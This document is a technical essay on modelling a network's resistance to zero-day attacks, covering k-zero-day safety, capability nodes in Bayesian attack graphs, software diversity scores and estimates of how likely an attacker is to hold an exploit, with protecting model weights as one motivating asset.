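Wang and colleagues give an example where software diversity doesn't help. Three web servers running the same software sit behind a firewall. Any of them can connect to a fourth machine, which runs ssh and is the attacker's target. The attacker needs only one web server, so the shortest route is a web flaw followed by an ssh flaw, and k is 2. It would still be 2 if an administrator installed three different web server products to keep one flaw from compromising all three.

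Whether machines can reach one another doesn't reliably predict whether diversity among them is useful, as a second network in the same article shows. The attacker has to go through a web server, then one of two file-transfer servers, then a file-sharing service on the target. The two file-transfer servers can connect to each other, so the same flaw lets an attacker move from one to the other. Giving them different software still leaves k at 3, because the attacker never needs both.

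Zhang and colleagues argue that "misplaced diversity may in fact hurt security". In their example, two web servers can reach a storage server, and the administrator changes one from Microsoft's web server to Apache. The attacker can now use a flaw in either product, which makes the network less secure, but k stays the same because the easiest route is no harder than before.

They also calculate the most that diversity could achieve. In the network with the three-step and four-step routes, the attacker currently needs two distinct flaws. Even if every service ran different software, the attacker would need only three, because the shortest route has three steps. They express this as a diversity score of 2/3. To raise k to 4, an administrator would have to change the network's layout.

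### Where to put a backup

Another of their case studies concerns a file server with a backup. Two web servers elsewhere in the network have a published flaw, which the attacker can exploit without a zero-day. Without a backup, the attacker needs two unknown flaws to compromise the file server, for example one in the mail service and one in the file-sharing service. Wang and colleagues then try placing the backup in three different locations.

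| Position of the backup | Shortest route to both servers | k |
|---|---|---|
| A place that gives the attacker no new shortcut | As before, with the file-sharing flaw used on both servers | 2 |
| Behind the second web server, with a connection to the main file server | The published web flaw twice, then the file-sharing flaw on both servers | 1 |
| Behind a file-transfer server | Mail flaw, file-transfer flaw, then the file-sharing flaw on both servers | 3 |

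In the second position, the administrator has to open a connection from the backup to the main server so that the backup can copy the files. An attacker who compromises the backup can then use the same connection.

The value of 3 assumes that the attacker has to capture both servers. This is true if the attacker wants to destroy the data, since one surviving copy would be enough to restore it, but an attacker who wants to steal the data needs only one copy. The 2010 paper allows for both cases by defining an asset with AND for availability and OR for confidentiality. With OR, the third position leaves k at 2, because the original route to the main server still works. When theft is the main concern, as with model weights, each extra copy gives the attacker another target, so it can lower k or leave it unchanged but can never raise it.

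Wang and colleagues also describe an administrator who moves a machine behind a second firewall, as a temporary fix for a flaw in its personal firewall, and keeps the same access rules. The move lowers k from 3 to 2, because the machine can now connect to a neighbour that leads to the asset. (The article gives the original value as 2, but the routes it lists each need three different flaws.)

### When a higher k means more risk

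These comparisons all treat zero-days as equally hard to get. Wang and colleagues do this deliberately, though they concede that some operating systems have a better reputation than others. Jibunoh and colleagues found that memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, was behind almost 71% of the 380 zero-day attacks in Google's collection for 2014–2025. That figure doesn't give us a probability for any particular product, and it may partly reflect which products attackers care about. But it makes it hard to believe that a product with little exposure to such errors is as likely to be attacked with a zero-day as one full of them.

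The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attacker needs one flaw to break into network A and has a 1% chance of holding an exploit for the product involved. Breaking into network B takes two flaws, in different products, and the attacker has a 30% chance of holding an exploit for each. If the two chances are independent, the attacker can break into B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, nine times the probability for A, even though B has the higher k.

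Even if every product is equally risky, k can be misleading because it depends only on the easiest route, not on how many routes there are. Suppose the attacker has a 0.08 probability of being able to exploit any given product (a later section discusses how to choose such a figure), and that the products are again independent.

| Network | k | Probability that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
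| One route that needs one flaw | 1 | 0.08 |
| One route that needs two flaws | 2 | 0.08² = 0.0064 |
| 20 routes that need two flaws each and share no product | 2 | 1 − (1 − 0.0064)²⁰ ≈ 0.12 |

The second and third networks have the same k, but an attacker is about 19 times as likely to get into the third. An attacker is also more likely to get into the third than the first, even though the third has a higher k. With these numbers, the risk passes 0.08 once there are thirteen routes.

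Twenty routes with no product in common would need 40 different products, which is unusual for the approaches to one server. In many real networks, the routes meet at the end. If every route ends with the same storage software, the attacker needs an exploit for that product, so the total probability can't exceed 0.08, however many routes there are.

But the routes don't have to be completely separate for the problem to appear. Suppose an attacker can enter through any of five products, and can then reach the data through any of four others, such as the storage software, the hypervisor, the management controller and the backup system. This also gives 20 routes, from only nine products. The attacker needs at least one exploit from each group:

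(1 − 0.92⁵) × (1 − 0.92⁴) ≈ 0.34 × 0.28 ≈ 0.097

That is still above 0.08, and nine products is a modest number for a large cluster.

Wang and colleagues reply to this sort of criticism that k is for ranking configurations, not for measuring risk, and that ranking needs weaker assumptions. They also suggest requiring a higher k when more zero-days are in circulation, but give no rule for how much higher. Their reply answers anyone who reads k = 2 as a probability, but it doesn't address the examples above, where the ranking itself is reversed. They also had no data from real intrusions to test the ranking against, a gap discussed in a later section.

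The ranking is most reliable when an administrator compares two versions of the same network and the change only removes routes, for instance by switching off a service or closing a connection. Such a change can't lower k or raise the probability of a break-in, so the two measures never rank the versions in opposite orders. But k may not reflect most of the benefit. Closing 19 of the 20 separate routes cuts the probability from 0.12 to 0.0064 and leaves k at 2. An analyst who reports k should therefore also report how many sets of k products would let an attacker in. The product-by-product check already lists these sets, and in this case the list would shrink from 20 pairs to one.

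## Modelling one exploit that works on many machines

A probability can distinguish between networks that have the same k, but like k, it has to account for an attacker who reuses one exploit on several machines. If an analyst gives each placeholder an independent probability, the Bayesian network treats every machine as a separate obstacle, and the resulting probability can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

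The usual solution is to give exploits of the same product a common parent node. *Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) instead linked these exploits directly to each other. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that direct links fail in some networks and replaced them with the common parent node.

### Linking the first use to the second

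Suppose an attacker outside the network can connect to a web server on host 1, and can connect to host 2 only from host 1. Both hosts run the same web server product. Zhang and colleagues assume a 0.08 probability that the attacker can exploit an unknown flaw in that product (the next section covers how to choose this number). If the graph treats the exploits on the two hosts as independent, the attacker captures both with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. That would be right for two different products, but it is too low here because the attacker can use the same flaw on both hosts.

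The 2014 method adds an arrow from the exploit on host 1 to the exploit on host 2. If the first succeeds, the second succeeds with probability 0.9, because the attacker already has working code. The probability that both succeed is therefore 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, about eleven times the 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 calculated by treating the exploits as independent.

The size of the effect depends on the probability the analyst assigns to later exploits when the attacker cannot reuse an earlier one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set this probability at 0.5 for later web exploits in their example. Sharing one web product across three machines raised the attacker's chance of reaching the target only from 0.007 to 0.0103.

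The arrow works as long as the attacker always reaches host 1 first. But if the attacker can also break through a firewall and connect straight to host 2, they may use the web exploit on either host first. To cover both orders, the analyst would need an arrow in each direction. Each probability would then depend on the other, and a Bayesian network can't contain such a loop.

The probability table that Zhang and colleagues print for this older method gives the exploit on host 2 a probability of zero whenever the exploit on host 1 has failed. That entry should be 0.08. The zero is harmless in their example, where the attacker has no other way onto host 1. But if the attacker could also capture host 1 through ssh, the same table would make the web server on host 2 impossible to exploit from there.

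### The capability node

The repair is a capability node, a shared parent that is true when the attacker holds a working exploit for a product type, wherever that product runs. Arrows go from this node to every placeholder for the product, and no arrows run between the placeholders. The node's probability is h, the holding probability. Each placeholder then has a table like this one, for the web server on host 2 when the attack comes from host 1:

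| Attacker holds a web server exploit | Attacker has an account on host 1 | Host 1 can connect to host 2 | Probability that the exploit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Any of the three is "no" | | | 0 |

The 0.9 is the instance success probability. (One diagram in the paper gives the capability node a probability of 0.008, apparently a misprint, since the text and the later examples use 0.08.)

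The machines' outcomes are linked because the analyst doesn't know whether the capability node is true. Before any attack, an exploit attempt on a reachable machine succeeds with probability 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. If we learn that the attacker has broken into one machine through the web server, the capability node must be true, and the probability for the next machine rises to 0.9. If we learn instead that an attempt failed, the attacker probably has no exploit, and the probability for the next machine falls to about 0.008. These probabilities are the same whichever machine the attacker tries first.

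### When sharing software helps

Zhang and colleagues work through two small cases. In one, the attacker must capture two machines to reach the goal. In the other, either machine is enough. If both machines run the same product, the attacker needs the capability and then needs the exploit to work:

- Both machines: 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648
- Either machine: 0.08 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0792

With a different product on each machine, and a 0.08 probability of success on each, the results are:

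- Both machines: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064
- Either machine: 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.1536

If the attacker needs both machines, using different products cuts the risk by a factor of ten. If either machine is enough, using different products nearly doubles the risk, because the attacker has two chances instead of one to hold a useful exploit.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the figures for different products leave out the 0.9. Zhang and colleagues add capability nodes only for products that appear in at least two placeholders, and a product that appears once gets a single probability of 0.08. As a result, installing a second copy of a product elsewhere would lower the modelled risk to the first copy from 0.08 to 0.072, which makes no sense. Giving every product a capability node is better. The figures for different products are then 0.0052 for both machines and 0.139 for either, and the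 conclusions stay the same.

With that correction, the probability of capturing both machines plus the probability of capturing at least one always equals the sum of the probabilities for the individual machines, here 0.144. Sharing a product raises the first probability and lowers the second by the same amount. For model weights, a second copy on the same storage software adds little to the risk of theft through the storage software (0.072 becomes 0.079), while a second copy on different software nearly doubles that risk. Different software is the better choice for protecting the weights from destruction.

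The error from assuming independence grows with the number of machines. Suppose an attacker needs to capture any one of 100 identical servers. If each server is treated as independent, with a 0.072 probability of capture, the attacker's probability of success is 1 − 0.928¹⁰⁰, or more than 0.999. With a capability node, it can't exceed 0.08, the probability that the attacker has the exploit, because an attacker without it fails on every server.

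### A score for diversity

Zhang and colleagues use these probabilities to score how much a network would gain from more varied software:

d3 = p′ / p

Here p is the probability that the attacker reaches the asset in the current network, and p′ is the lowest probability achievable by replacing some of the repeated products with different ones. When the attacker needs both machines, d3 = 0.0064 / 0.0648, or about 0.1. When either machine is enough, using different products would raise the probability, so p′ equals p and d3 is 1. A network can therefore get a perfect score while running the same software everywhere, and the score doesn't measure how likely a break-in is.

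The 2014 definition always took p′ from the network with every product different, and described the ratio as a conditional probability. In the either-machine case, the ratio would be 0.1536 / 0.0792 = 1.94, which cannot be a probability. Using the lowest possible p′ fixes this, but requires finding the best arrangement of products, which is itself a hard problem.

As a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing p′ with the probability of the route with the fewest steps, assuming a different product at each step. They argue that no arrangement of products could bring the risk below this value. Their own either-machine case is a small counterexample, since the shortest route has a probability of 0.08 and the whole network has 0.0792. The missing factor of 0.9 causes this discrepancy too, and including it lowers the shortest route's probability to 0.072.

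Their larger example is the network with the three-step and four-step routes, where k is 2. The attacker can exploit a web server on the first machine, and can reach a second web server from there or by breaking a firewall. From either web server, the attacker can reach a machine that runs ssh, and from that machine a target with both a web service and a remote shell. The shortest route has three steps, so the shortcut gives 0.08³ = 0.000512. For the network as it stands, they calculate p = 0.0052. The attacker needs both the web exploit and the ssh exploit. The probability of having both is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and an attacker who has both reaches the target about 81% of the time. The score is 0.000512 / 0.0052, or about 0.1.

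The shortcut gives only a lower limit for d3, so varied software could make the network at most ten times safer. With a different web product on each of the three machines and the same inputs, p is about 0.00095, which is a little over a fivefold improvement. The true d3 score therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.18. Calculating p for the specific change being considered is worthwhile before paying for new software based on a d3 score.

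Zhang and colleagues also tested their scores on simulated attackers, each able to exploit a random set of products. More variety among products stopped more attackers from reaching the goal, and it helped more when attackers could at first reach only 10% of the exploits than when they could reach 50%. Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers can reuse exploits, so the test doesn't show how often real attackers do.

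### Libraries, products and hosts

Real products are often partly similar. Zhang, Xin and colleagues point out in *CASFinder* that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, exposed the memory of servers running Apache, Nginx and the Cyrus mail server. Microsoft's web server was immune, but an administrator who had replaced Apache with Nginx for diversity would have gained no protection.

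We can extend the capability node to cover this by adding layers:

1. A library node is true if the attacker holds an exploit for the shared library.
2. A product node is true if the attacker holds an exploit for the product's own code, or if the library node is true and the attacker can reach the library's flaw through that product.
3. A build node is true if the exploit works on a particular version and configuration, which a whole group of machines may share.
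4. The placeholder for a machine needs the product node, the build node and the usual access conditions.

Suppose the attacker has a 0.08 probability of being able to exploit each of two products. Both contain the same library, and 0.03 is the probability that the attacker holds an exploit for it that works through either product. To keep each product's total at 0.08, the probability for its own code has to be about 0.052. Leaving out failures on individual machines, we get:

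| Relationship between the products | Attacker can exploit both | Attacker can exploit at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0.0064 | 0.154 |
| Same library | 0.033 | 0.127 |
| Same product | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The build node matters most in a cluster where administrators install every machine from one disk image. If an exploit fails on one of these machines because of a setting in the image, it will fail on all of them. Suppose the attacker must capture ten identical machines in a row, and the exploit has a 10% chance of failing on each. If the failures are independent, the attacker captures all ten with probability 0.08 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. If they all come from the image, the probability is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. Crashes and other accidents can still have their own probability on each machine.

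Another reason to model success by target machine is that Zhang and colleagues draw a separate placeholder for each machine an attack might come from. In their larger example, the attacker can try ssh on one machine from either of two web servers, and each attempt has its own 0.9 probability of success. If the attempt from the first server fails, the attacker therefore gets an independent second chance against the same program. In a cluster where hundreds of machines can connect to each other, this would push the probability of success almost to 1. Placeholders with the same target and product should share one success variable, unless the source of the attack affects whether it succeeds.

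### Estimating how much products share

Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the source code of Chrome versions released within about two days of each other in January 2015. Two versions from the same development branch differed in only three files. Between two branches, 9,338 of roughly 75,000 files had changed, which gave a similarity of 0.875 by files. The similarity by lines was 0.937. They applied these figures to a simpler score instead of d3. That score divides the effective number of different products by the number of installations, and it rose from 0.25 to 0.262 for a set of four versions from two branches. The similarity figures could serve as a first guess at the chance that two versions share a flaw, but only if flaws are spread evenly through the code.

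Comparing published flaws avoids that assumption. Li, Feng and Hankin (2018), in *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources*, measured the similarity of two products by dividing the number of published flaws they share by the number found in either. The similarity was 0.697 for Windows 8.1 and Windows 10, 0.208 for Ubuntu 14.04 and Debian 8.0, and 0.005 for Chrome and Firefox. Some of these values may be too low because the national database they used doesn't always list every affected product.

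Li and colleagues then use the similarity as the probability that an exploit for one product also works on the other. This wrongly divides the number of shared flaws by the combined total for both products, when it should be divided by the number in the product the attacker can already exploit. Of the 453 flaws in Windows 10, 421 also affected Windows 8.1, so going by past flaws, an attacker with an exploit for Windows 10 has about a 93% chance of being able to use it on 8.1.

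Their model also replaces the usual 0.08 with the similarity when two consecutive steps attack the same type of service. Windows 10 and Ubuntu had no published flaws in common, so the model gives an attacker who has just used a Windows exploit no chance against Ubuntu. But the attacker might have a separate exploit for each. The layered version allows for this because each product keeps its own node.

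Applying the similarity separately at each step causes a further error. In an introductory example, Li and colleagues assume a 50% chance that an exploit for one product works on another, and put the attacker's chance of reaching the target at about 0.125, which matches three changes of product at 0.5 each. But if the exploit works on both products at the first change, it will also work at the later ones, so the answer should be 0.5. A shared node gives this result because it is either true or false for the whole attack.

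Zhang, Xin and colleagues looked for copied code, which software documentation rarely records. Their tool finds similar passages in two programs and counts the calls in those passages to input and output functions, where outside data could do damage. They ran it on 293 open-source C programs, including web servers, databases and firewalls, and found at least one such call in 9,852 of more than 80,000 comparisons. Many of these calls are probably harmless, so the count doesn't give a probability. It is more useful for choosing which pairs of products to examine by hand, but only when the source code is available.

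### What happens when a shared component is missing

Suppose an attacker has to get through three different products to reach a server and has a 0.08 probability of holding an exploit for each. If the products have nothing in common, the probability of holding all three is 0.08³, or about 0.0005. Now suppose all three contain the same library, and the attacker has a 0.01 probability of holding an exploit for it that works through each product. The probability of getting through is then at least 0.01, about twenty times as high, and k is 1 instead of 3.

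An expert who reviewed the inputs one by one would miss this omission, because the probability for each product on its own is still 0.08. The mistake affects only combinations of products, where the model overstates both the protection from a series of barriers and the danger from a set of alternative entrances.

An analyst can check this by adding a hypothetical shared library to every product on the most likely routes, giving it a small probability such as 0.01, and reducing the other probabilities so that each product's total stays the same. If the result rises sharply, it depends heavily on the assumption that the products share no components, and someone should compare their component lists. Products that share no code can still be compromised together if the same attacker is good at finding flaws in all of them, which a later section covers.

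### Calculating the result

Capability nodes make exact calculation harder because they connect distant parts of the graph. Simulation is often easier. In each run, the program randomly selects which library and product exploits the attacker holds, then which builds and machines they work on. It keeps those selections fixed for the whole run and searches forward to find what the attacker can reach. The estimate is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches the asset. If the model's exact probability is 0.005, an estimate from 100,000 runs will usually be within about 10% of it. The forward search also works when machines can attack each other, which would create loops in an ordinary Bayesian network.

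### Bayesian networks for investigating an attack

Some papers with similar titles use Bayesian networks to reconstruct attacks that have already left traces. In *Towards Probabilistic Identification of Zero-day Attack Paths* (2016), Sun, Dai and colleagues build a network from records of system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system). Its nodes are successive versions of processes, files and network sockets, and its arrows follow the flow of information between them. They enter alerts from security tools as evidence, allowing for false alarms, and calculate which objects the attacker has probably infected. Linking those objects gives the attack path. In a longer 2018 paper, *Using Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Identification of Zero-Day Attack Paths*, they explain that the method relies on attackers rarely using zero-days for every step, so that some steps set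 off an alarm. The method doesn't need a holding probability, and it can't estimate the chance of a future break-in. It could help a defender discover that an attacker had used an unknown flaw, which would be a reason to set the matching capability node to true.

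## Setting the probability that an attacker holds an exploit

Most of the calculations so far set the probability that an attacker can exploit a given product at 0.08. A different value changes the final probability and can change which of two networks looks safer. At 0.08, an attacker was more likely to get into the network with 20 separate two-flaw routes (0.12) than the one with a single one-flaw route (0.08). At 0.04, the order reverses (0.03 against 0.04).

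The probability that an attacker holds an exploit has to be specific to an attacker, a product and a date. A criminal group that buys its tools and a state service with its own researchers will have very different chances of holding an exploit for the same program. The date matters because a patch can suddenly make an exploit useless.

The statement also needs to specify the product's version and whether the exploit requires a login. An exploit for last year's version may fail on this year's, and one that works only after logging in won't get an outsider through a remote-access gateway. A complete statement would be: "On 1 December, this service holds an exploit that gives an outsider control of version 9 of our gateway without a login." Two experts can then disagree about the probability and still know they are judging the same statement.

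### Where 0.08 comes from

Zhang and colleagues let an analyst give each product its own probability, based for instance on its history of flaws. Where that is impossible or undesirable, they offer a single value for every product. To set this value, they assume that a zero-day has no available fix, an unconfirmed report and the maximum base score in CVSS, the public severity scale. They say this gives a nominal value of 0.8, which they convert to a probability of 0.08. They consider 0.08 reasonably low for a zero-day because the lowest existing CVSS score was 1.7.

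The probability Zhang and colleagues use doesn't follow from the maximum CVSS base score they chose. CVSS runs from 0 to 10, so the maximum divided by ten is 1, and the adjustments for a missing fix and an unconfirmed report lower a score by only about a tenth. The researchers chose the maximum to be conservative, but their value is lower than that of the mildest published flaw.

The probability that an attacker holds an exploit depends on how often the attacker finds or buys flaws and how long those flaws stay secret. A severity score rates a flaw that somebody has already found, so even a correct conversion of the score into a probability would not give the holding probability.

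Even for published flaws, a high severity score may not mean a high chance of exploitation. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2025) gives the example of a flaw in a solar company's cloud service that scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. A separate estimate, built from daily forecasts of real attacks, put the chance that anyone had exploited it at 4.8%. Severity may not predict lifetime either. The Intercept (2017) reported that, in a collection of secret exploits studied by RAND, an American research organisation, severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to get a quick fix. The sample was probably too small to settle the matter.

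Researchers have kept using severity scores anyway. In April 2026, Mishra derived the prior probability of a flaw in each part of the Linux kernel from CVSS scores and past defects. Unlike severity scores, past defects at least record how often people have found flaws.

### Expert estimates, attack surfaces and prices

One alternative is to ask experts how much work it takes to find a flaw. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt did this in 2012 for penetration testers, who are hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Across all the kinds of project in the survey, the experts' estimates implied that two weeks of testing would give an even chance of finding a severe new flaw. If testers find flaws at a constant rate, one who works on a single product all year would find about 18 such flaws.

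At that rate, almost any state service that assigned one competent person to a product would soon have something to use. Most of the doubt would then be about whether the attacker had looked for a flaw. This division helps because an analyst can often say which products a state would find worth the effort. But these are opinions about testing, and a flaw that a tester reports isn't yet a working exploit.

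Another approach is to measure a program's attack surface, which is the set of ways an outsider can interact with it, such as the functions it exposes, the connections it accepts and the data it reads. Zhang and colleagues' *Network Attack Surface* extends this idea from single programs to whole networks. The measure can support a claim that one gateway offers more openings than another. But it has no unit of time and refers to no attacker, so an analyst can use it to adjust an existing rate but not to set the initial one.

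Exploit prices involve real buyers, and *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) reproduces the figures RAND gathered. Most exploits on the grey or government market sold for $50,000–$100,000 and some for up to $300,000, while a complete attack on an iPhone rarely approached $1 million. Those prices are nearly a decade old, but even several times as much would be trivial for a state. Money therefore isn't the obstacle, but we can't infer from the price whether anyone has an exploit for a particular product to sell. A high price can also mean either that exploits are scarce or that many people want them.

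The purchase price of an exploit is also much lower than the cost of always having one that works, because exploits expire. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimate that keeping at least five working weapons costs $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. They call their cost inputs rough, and the total includes the cost of the software an attacker installs after breaking in.

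Huang and colleagues tried to improve on raw severity scores for flaws that have no public identifier. They multiply four CVSS ratings (access over a network, complexity, required privileges and user involvement) and get 0.4729 for their example. Because an assessor's rating of an undocumented flaw is unreliable, they then average this product with a prior estimate, giving more weight to the one with the smaller assumed error. The prior is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the product has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the weighted average is 0.4984.

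The prior gets 94% of the weight in that average. Changing only the prior to 0.08 gives a result of about 0.10. Huang and colleagues describe their prior of 0.5 as a toy value and show that the result barely changes when the rating becomes even less reliable, because the rating already contributed very little. Their method is a reasonable way to combine two estimates, but it still requires someone to find a prior.

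### The stock formula

A prior can be based on how often an attacker gains a usable exploit and how long each one stays usable, both of which people have at least tried to measure. If an attacker gains exploits for a product at a rate of r a year and each stays usable for L years on average, the attacker is expected to hold rL usable exploits for it at any given time. In the same way, a café that gets 20 customers an hour, each staying for half an hour on average, has 10 customers in it on average.

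We need the probability that the stock isn't empty. If exploits arrive at random and independently of each other, the number in stock follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of zero is exp(−rL). Therefore:

h = 1 − exp(−rL)

Suppose an attacker gains one exploit for a product every five years, so r = 0.2. If each lasts two years, the expected stock is 0.4 and h is 0.33. If each lasts 6.9 years, the expected stock is 1.38 and h is 0.75. Lifetimes affect h only through their mean.

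We can also check a value of h by solving the formula for rL. For h = 0.08, rL is about 0.083. The attacker would then gain one exploit for the product every 24 years with a two-year lifetime, or every 83 years with a 6.9-year lifetime. That rate might be fair for an obscure program of no interest to intelligence services, but it is hard to believe for a state attacker targeting a widely used remote-access gateway.

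The formula rests on assumptions that can fail in ways that make a large difference:

- It describes a stock that has had time to build up. If a product has existed for only two years, then with r = 0.2 and L = 6.9 the expected stock is about 0.35 instead of 1.38, and h is 0.29.
- Exploits may arrive in batches. A researcher who understands a badly written component may find three flaws in it, and the developer may later remove all three by rewriting it. If every find is a batch of three that live and die together, the same r and L give h = 0.37 instead of 0.75.
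- The analyst doesn't know r. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its average is 0.2, but the average of the two resulting values of h is only 0.47 when L is 6.9.

All three make h lower than the simple formula's answer. In the third case, the right procedure is to calculate h for each plausible rate and average the results, rather than put the average rate into the formula.

### How long an exploit lasts

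The 6.9-year figure comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), which used data on 207 zero-day exploits and their vulnerabilities, covering 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private research group that RAND called BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a nation-state. RAND measured a vulnerability's life from its private discovery until it became publicly known.

Many of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended. Leaving them out would have made lifetimes look too short, so RAND used Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical statistics that accounts for patients still alive at the end of a trial. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. RAND then fitted an exponential curve to the survival data and calculated the area under it, which gave a mean lifetime of 6.9 years.

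That area is the mean, so 6.9 years is the right type of number for the stock formula. The median of the fitted curve would be about 4.8 years. The fit is imperfect, because the curve has a quarter of vulnerabilities gone after 2.0 years, but in the data this took only 1.5. About 0.9 of the 6.9 years is also extrapolated from the part of the curve beyond year 14, where the dataset ends.

Other estimates are much shorter. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that an executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, had seen an average closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. He had commercial experience but gave no data. Exploits that customers are actively using may well be discovered sooner than those kept unused in a collection, which could explain part of the gap.

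In a later RAND report, Tierney and colleagues estimated how long 233 zero-days had been usable before a patch came out. The data ran from 2014 to August 2022, and attackers had exploited nearly all of the flaws. Since nobody usually records when a flaw entered a program, they counted from the last major release before the flaw's discovery. Mean lifetimes by product type ranged from 73 days for web development software to 1,115 days for enterprise IT infrastructure such as routers and mail servers.

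Because that clock starts at the last major release, the method underestimates the lifetime of any flaw older than that release. If a flaw had been in a browser for six years and dozens of releases, the method would record only the last few weeks or months. The sample also includes only zero-days that somebody caught, so it leaves out exploits that have lasted because nobody noticed them.

An older study, by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec, measured the attacks themselves. They used records of malicious files that had reached the computers of customers who agreed to share data, as The Register (2012) reported. Their summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), describes how they searched those records for files known to exploit a particular vulnerability, then checked when each file had first appeared on the internet. If a file appeared before the vulnerability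 became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack. For 2008–2011, they identified 18 vulnerabilities that had been exploited before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* gives the range as 19 days to 30 months.

The 312-day figure excludes any time an attacker held the exploit before using it. It is also based on exploits in files on ordinary customers' computers, where someone had a fair chance of noticing them.

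The choice among these lifetimes has a large effect on h. The table keeps the rate at one new exploit every five years.

| Source of the lifetime | Mean lifetime | h when r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon: a private group's exploits | 6.9 years | 0.75 |
| Tierney and colleagues: enterprise IT infrastructure (10 cases) | 1,115 days | 0.46 |
| Tierney and colleagues: firewalls and other security products (9 cases) | 516 days | 0.25 |
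| Motherboard: an exploit seller's experience | About 1 year | 0.18 |
| *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*: detected attacks | 312 days | 0.16 |
| Tierney and colleagues: desktop operating systems (60 cases) | 165 days | 0.09 |

Some of the rows are unreliable because their samples are small. The median for enterprise IT infrastructure is 510 days, less than half the mean, because a few very old flaws (four of them in Microsoft's Exchange mail server) raise the mean. The formula requires the mean, so using the median would be an error, but a mean that depends so heavily on a few flaws could easily be wrong.

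For a server product whose supplier maintains it and whose operator patches it promptly, one to three years seems a sensible range for L, and 6.9 years can test the high end. L should be longer for equipment that rarely gets updates. Ablon distinguishes vulnerabilities that nobody has touched from those that a developer unknowingly removed by rewriting the code. Exploits for the second type can still work on old versions, so she advises attackers to consider keeping them. The defender therefore partly controls L. If an operator takes six months to install each patch, every exploit lasts six months longer on that network than the supplier's records indicate.

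### What rediscovery adds

An attacker's exploit usually stops working because somebody else finds the same flaw and reports it. The RAND study is often cited for a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year. That figure is too low to use as the expiry rate in the formula, because it implies a mean exploit lifetime of about 17 years. The same study found a mean of 6.9 years, which implies that 13–14% of exploits expire each year.

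The difference comes from how RAND calculated the rate. The researchers divided the 14 years into intervals, counted the share of secret vulnerabilities that had become public by the end of each one, discarded those vulnerabilities, and took the median share. A vulnerability found halfway through an interval still counted, even though it had only half the time to become public. The result also depends heavily on the interval's length: 0.87% for 90 days, 5.7% for a year, and 40% for a single 14-year interval. The survival analysis handles these problems better, so the lifetime is the figure to use.

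Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a different type of data and got a much higher rate than RAND's 5.7%. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in products such as web browsers and Android, and estimated that two or more people independently discover 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. This conflicts with RAND's findings less than people usually claim. If rediscovery at that rate were the only thing that ended an exploit's life, the mean lifetime would be about 4.5 to 6 years, which isn't far from RAND's 6.9.

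Neither dataset is quite what we want. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws that people had reported, and those are probably easier to find than the ones that stay secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the RAND dataset as small and possibly idiosyncratic. It also objects that RAND measured how often a secret flaw becomes public, while critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival service finds it and keeps quiet.

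That objection matters less for an attack graph than for the debate about whether governments should disclose the flaws they know about. If a second state secretly finds the same flaw, the first state's exploit keeps working, so this doesn't shorten L. Public disclosure, which RAND measured, does shorten L because it leads to a patch.

### How often an attacker gains an exploit

The other quantity, r, is harder to find because attackers don't publish what they acquire. The RAND collection gives a rough idea of r for one group. Its 207 entries over 14 years average almost 15 a year across all products, and we can break that rate down by vendor.

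| Vendor | Entries, 2002–2016 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 55 | 3.9 |
| Linux | 39 | 2.8 |
| Apple | 14 | 1.0 |
| Sun/Oracle | 11 | 0.8 |
| Each of the other 60 vendors, on average | About 1.5 | 0.1 |

These exploits are counted by vendor rather than by product, and many of them would be no use against a server on a network. Ablon sorts most of them by type: 71 worked remotely, 76 needed existing access to the machine and 25 attacked client software. Remote exploits were therefore about 41% of those with a recorded type. If that share holds for the smaller vendors, the group gained about 0.043 remote exploits a year for each smaller vendor. With a two-year lifetime, h comes to 0.083.

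So the standard default happens to suit a typical minor vendor in BUSBY's collection, although Zhang and colleagues derived it on other grounds. It doesn't suit the large vendors, since the same calculation gives 0.48 for all Sun/Oracle products together and 0.96 for all Microsoft products. An analyst would have to divide those rates among each vendor's products, giving a popular server a larger share than an obscure one.

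These rates are probably too high in some ways and too low in others. They include only vendors for which BUSBY had at least one vulnerability, which makes the average for small vendors too high. The collection also includes vulnerabilities for which nobody completed an exploit. The rates may be too low for a state, which may have several teams and outside suppliers, because BUSBY was a single group. The rates also changed over time. Ablon notes that protections introduced around 2007 shifted the group from one type of memory error to another, and that developers may have found more exploits early on because they took the easy ones first.

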